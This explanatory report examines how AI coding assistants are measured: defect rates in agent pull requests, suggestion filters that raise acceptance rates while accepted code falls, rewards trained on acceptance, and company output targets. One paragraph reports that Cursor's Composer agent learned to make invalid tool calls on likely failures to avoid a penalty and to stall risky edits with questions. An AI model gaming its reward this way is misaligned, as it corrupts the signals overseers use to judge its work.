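Agents' merged code could also need more fixes than people's because reviewers catch fewer of its faults before the merge, even if it was no worse when submitted. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

Closer scrutiny before the merge lowers the count of faults found later, but after the merge it raises the count, because a maintainer who distrusts agents and rereads their code will find more of its faults within 30 days.

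### Projects that started using Cursor

He and colleagues compared whole projects before and after they began using Cursor, without trying to identify which code was AI-written. They found 806 GitHub projects with a Cursor configuration file and treated the date of the file's first commit as the adoption date. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that didn't adopt Cursor but had similar activity and growth beforehand.

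Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the comparison projects to estimate what would have happened without Cursor. Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 150 in a typical adopting project and from 100 to 115 in the comparison projects. Without Cursor, the adopting project would presumably also have reached 115, so the estimated effect is an increase of about 30% (150 ÷ 115 ≈ 1.30).

Static-analysis warnings increased in the study by He and colleagues, and code complexity rose by 41%. Development sped up at first, with three to five times as many lines added in the first month. The extra speed was gone after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity persisted.

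More code usually means more warnings, even if its quality stays the same. A project with 20,000 lines that normally grows by 1,000 a month would reach 22,000 lines in two months. If it added 4,000 a month instead, it would reach 28,000 lines and, at the same number of warnings per line, have 27% more warnings. He et al. report that the increase in complexity persists when they account for the pace of development, so code volume doesn't fully explain that increase.

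The method also assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways if nobody had adopted Cursor. A team might start using Cursor just as it begins a large new feature, which would bring more code and more warnings with any tool. Matching projects on past activity can't account for such plans. The comparison projects may also have used Copilot or a chatbot, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already using, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

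The data describe whole projects, so they don't show whether a particular warning came from an accepted suggestion. A person could have written the line that caused it without using Cursor, even though it was installed. This may not matter much to a company deciding whether to introduce the tool, since it has to deal with the extra warnings either way.

### Does more review mean fewer fixes?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to linking recorded checking with later defects. They compared merged agent pull requests that later needed a verified fix with those that didn't, looking at how long each had been under review and how many review items, such as comments, it had received.

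Across all projects, the pull requests that needed a fix had spent less time under review and received fewer review items. The differences were small (Cliff's deltas of −0.22 and −0.24), but they fit the idea that review prevents defects. Among pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, however, one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Review time made no significant difference in this comparison.

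Both results can be true. For example, a cautious project might have about 20 review comments on each pull request and need fixes for 1% of them, while a hasty project has 2 comments and needs fixes for 10%. Across the two projects, more comments go with fewer fixes. Within each project, more comments can still go with more fixes, because reviewers probably comment most on difficult changes, which are also the most likely to go wrong.

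Commit counts support this explanation. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, which suggests that work that was harder to finish was also more likely to contain mistakes. The number of changed files is only a rough control for difficulty, since a one-file change to a payment system can be harder than renaming a function in 30 files.

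These records begin when somebody opens the pull request, so they don't show whether the developer had already read the agent's code or run the tests. None of the studies described here links such checks in an editor's log to defects found later in the same code. To measure whether checking prevents defects, researchers could randomly assign similar changes to lighter or closer review, then count the defects in both groups with the same tests.

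## What happens when companies optimise these numbers?

Vendors use these measures to decide which suggestions to show and how to train the next model. The easiest way to raise an acceptance rate is to hide suggestions that developers would probably reject. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30. A filter then hides 50 of the 100, including 5 that developers would have accepted. Developers now accept 25 of the 50 they see, so the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50% even though they accept fewer suggestions. The filter is worthwhile only if the time saved by hiding the other 45 outweighs the loss of those 5, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that time.

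### Hiding what developers would reject

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tried to work out when a suggestion is worth showing. Ignoring the time it takes to appear, it should save time on average if its chance of acceptance is above

time to check it ÷ (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If checking takes 3 seconds, writing 20 and editing 5, the threshold is 3 ÷ (20 − 5), or 20%. But the researchers couldn't predict checking time well from Copilot's logs, as their best model explained only 13% of its variance. They could predict acceptance much better, so they built a filter that relied on predicted acceptance alone.

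The filter has two stages. The first model looks at the code and the programmer's recent actions and, if it is confident enough, decides whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generates one. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides. The researchers tested the filter on old logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, so nobody worked with it during the study. At a cautious setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those.

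A stronger filter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expect this to be an overestimate. Their own figures imply about 38%. Of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 of the accepted ones, or about a fifth. That leaves 179 accepted out of 471 shown. The published formula gives 45.6% because it subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions when it should subtract 4.6% of all suggestions.

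A filter can also work without access to the code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances to decide whether to request a suggestion. Before the filter, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 (34.2%).

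The filter can't have caused the whole increase. At the old rate, developers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions. Even if the filter had blocked none of those 403, the rate would have reached only 403 ÷ 1,422, or 28%. The tasks or the developers' familiarity with the tool may also have changed. Only nine people used it regularly, and the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning people to groups at random.

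JetBrains has run controlled tests in its own editors. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, describe a "trigger" model, which decides whether to request a completion, and a "filter" model, which decides whether to show it. The table gives the relative change compared with users who didn't have the model in question:

| Model and language | Acceptance rate | Share of code from completions |
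|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Filter, Python | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Filter, Kotlin | +47.6% | −13.9% |
| Trigger, Kotlin | +2.7% | −2.4% |

The three filter tests had only 62 to 151 users per group, and their falls in completed code are not statistically significant. But completed code fell in all three languages, and the trigger test, which had about 3,500 users, found a small but significant fall. As in the invented example, the acceptance rate rose while the amount of accepted code fell. De Moor and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and question whether short-term measures like these show any lasting gain in productivity.

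These filters may also treat careful and careless developers differently. In Al Awad and colleagues' model, the strongest predictor was how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions. A developer who rejects many suggestions would therefore see fewer of them than one who accepts nearly everything. None of the three studies tested whether this happens, or whether the code the filters hid was wrong.

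### Training a model on acceptance

Cursor trained its completion model, Tab, directly on developers' decisions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works. In reinforcement learning, a model produces varied outputs, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

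0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximises its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The simplified reward discourages wrong suggestions only if developers accept them less often than right ones. The careful team described earlier accepts 90% of right suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.65 for a right suggestion and −0.15 for a wrong one. The indifferent team accepts 58% of each, so the average reward is 0.33 for both and training doesn't discourage the wrong ones. Cursor's users are presumably somewhere in between, but Jain doesn't report how much of the accepted code was right.

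Jain reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub gives similar figures for three updates to Copilot's next edit suggestions. If the acceptance rates are per suggestion shown, multiplying the two changes gives the change in accepted suggestions:

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
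| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April update clearly led developers to accept more suggestions. After the other three, they accepted about as many as before and had fewer to dismiss. Fewer dismissals are still a benefit, and GitHub made the May change because developers had complained about too many suggestions. But a manager who saw the acceptance rate rise by a quarter might wrongly think developers were accepting a quarter more code from the tool.

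Training on acceptance could also favour short suggestions, since the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole of it. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 Python problems whose solutions they knew. They cut each solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot's logs to score each fragment's chance of acceptance. When the program already contained at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment came from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems, and was the first token alone in at least 40. Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would also have biased the model towards them.

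### Counting the code that stays

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for "accepted and retained characters", the text that developers accept and then keep. GitHub claims that a newer model increased accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

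The 20% increase doesn't show that more of each suggestion stays in the final code, although GitHub says it does. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, 12% more acceptances and 7% longer suggestions would be enough to produce the increase (1.12 × 1.07 ≈ 1.20), even if developers deleted the same share of the text. GitHub also doesn't say how long the characters have to remain.

An early version of the model also learned during reinforcement learning to write long completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for them. Counting retained characters wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because developers may leave unnecessary comments in.

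Codeium, another maker of coding assistants, proposed a different replacement. Codeium's *The Golden Metrics* defines characters per opportunity as the product of five factors:

share of opportunities where the tool attempts a suggestion × share of attempts that reach the developer × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

An opportunity is any action in the editor, such as typing a character. Most of the factors cancel, so the measure equals accepted characters divided by opportunities. In the filter example, suppose there are 1,000 opportunities and each accepted suggestion has 40 characters. The filter cuts accepted suggestions from 30 to 25, so the measure falls from 1.2 (30 × 40 ÷ 1,000) to 1.0 (25 × 40 ÷ 1,000), a loss that the acceptance rate does not show.

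Codeium is also wrong to claim that nobody can game the measure. If the tool adds a 20-character comment to each of the 25 accepted suggestions, the measure rises from 1.0 to 1.5, even if developers delete every comment a second later. Codeium has a commercial interest in the measure too, because it believes its own tool scores highest, though it admits it doesn't know competitors' scores for suggestions at the end of a line. It even thinks a small loss in characters per opportunity is probably acceptable for a large gain in acceptance rate, because developers enjoy pressing Tab.

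Cursor measures its coding agents' Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz say Cursor uses this measure to compare versions of its agent, and treats manual corrections or requests for fixes as signs of a poorer first answer. Cursor also uses a language model to assess users' replies. The company treats moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job, and pasting in an error report as a sign that the user is probably dissatisfied.

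Both signals depend on users checking the work, so the Keep Rate, like other measures of retained code, can rise because users check less. If the groups in an experiment check equally carefully, a higher Keep Rate is decent evidence of better code. But a version whose code looks more convincing or is harder to read might also score higher because users find fewer of its mistakes.

Agents can learn to exploit such rewards. Cursor trained an agent called Composer on signals from real use and at first left invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, which avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor says it fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

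### A target of twice as many pull requests

Companies also set targets for their developers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company announced a "2×" goal for engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from the company and the AI use of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

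The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the earlier study of Cursor, and estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Some other methods gave much smaller estimates.

Code review changed too:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
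|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were now about 310. The number with a person's written comment therefore rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

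Reverts didn't increase as a share of pull requests. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that reverts miss many defects, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and people were looking at a smaller share of the code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes were for older bugs or for new ones in AI-written code.

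They also looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. Output barely changed when the company announced the target and rose only as each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. The added pull requests were not mainly routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

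These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but the check on size can miss split pull requests when an AI tool writes longer code. Suppose a developer used to complete a task in one pull request of 35 lines, and an AI tool writes 120 lines for the same task. The developer could split those into two pull requests of 60 lines each. The number of pull requests would double and their typical size would rise from 35 to 60 lines, although the company got the same feature.

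The study doesn't show that the target caused the decline in human review. The increase in AI-written code could have overwhelmed reviewers even without a target, and the researchers had no similar company for comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines also fell across 224 organisations with AI projects. That suggests a wider trend, though the measure also falls when pull requests get longer and the number of comments stays the same.

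### Targets for AI use

Other companies have set targets for AI use itself. One Meta division expected 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of 2026, according to documents seen by Business Insider and cited in People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*. It is unclear whether the targets affect performance reviews, and Meta said it rewards results rather than use alone. He and colleagues note that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. None of these reports mentions a target for acceptance rates.

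Amazon is the clearest reported case of employees gaming a measure of AI use. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company shut down an internal AI leaderboard over "tokenmaxxing", or using AI heavily to look productive. Amazon then revised its guideline for software engineers to make clear that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*.

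The same could happen with acceptance. A developer who accepts 30 of 100 suggestions could accept another 20 and delete them immediately. The rate would rise to 50%, as it did with the filter, but this time the tool would have shown the same suggestions and the developer would have kept the same code. Measuring retained code would reveal this, since only 30 of the 50 accepted suggestions would remain.

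A target for retained code could do more harm, because it would give developers a reason to keep code they doubt. A target for AI's share of code would discourage corrections by hand. An engineer with 600 AI lines and 400 handwritten ones has an AI share of 60%. If they ask an agent to rewrite 150 of the handwritten lines, the share rises to 75%, whether or not the program improves. These effects are plausible, but none of the studies described here has measured them.

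He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Reviewers could game the review targets as well. The researchers count a review as substantive if it contains a comment written by a person, so a comment that says only "looks good" would qualify.
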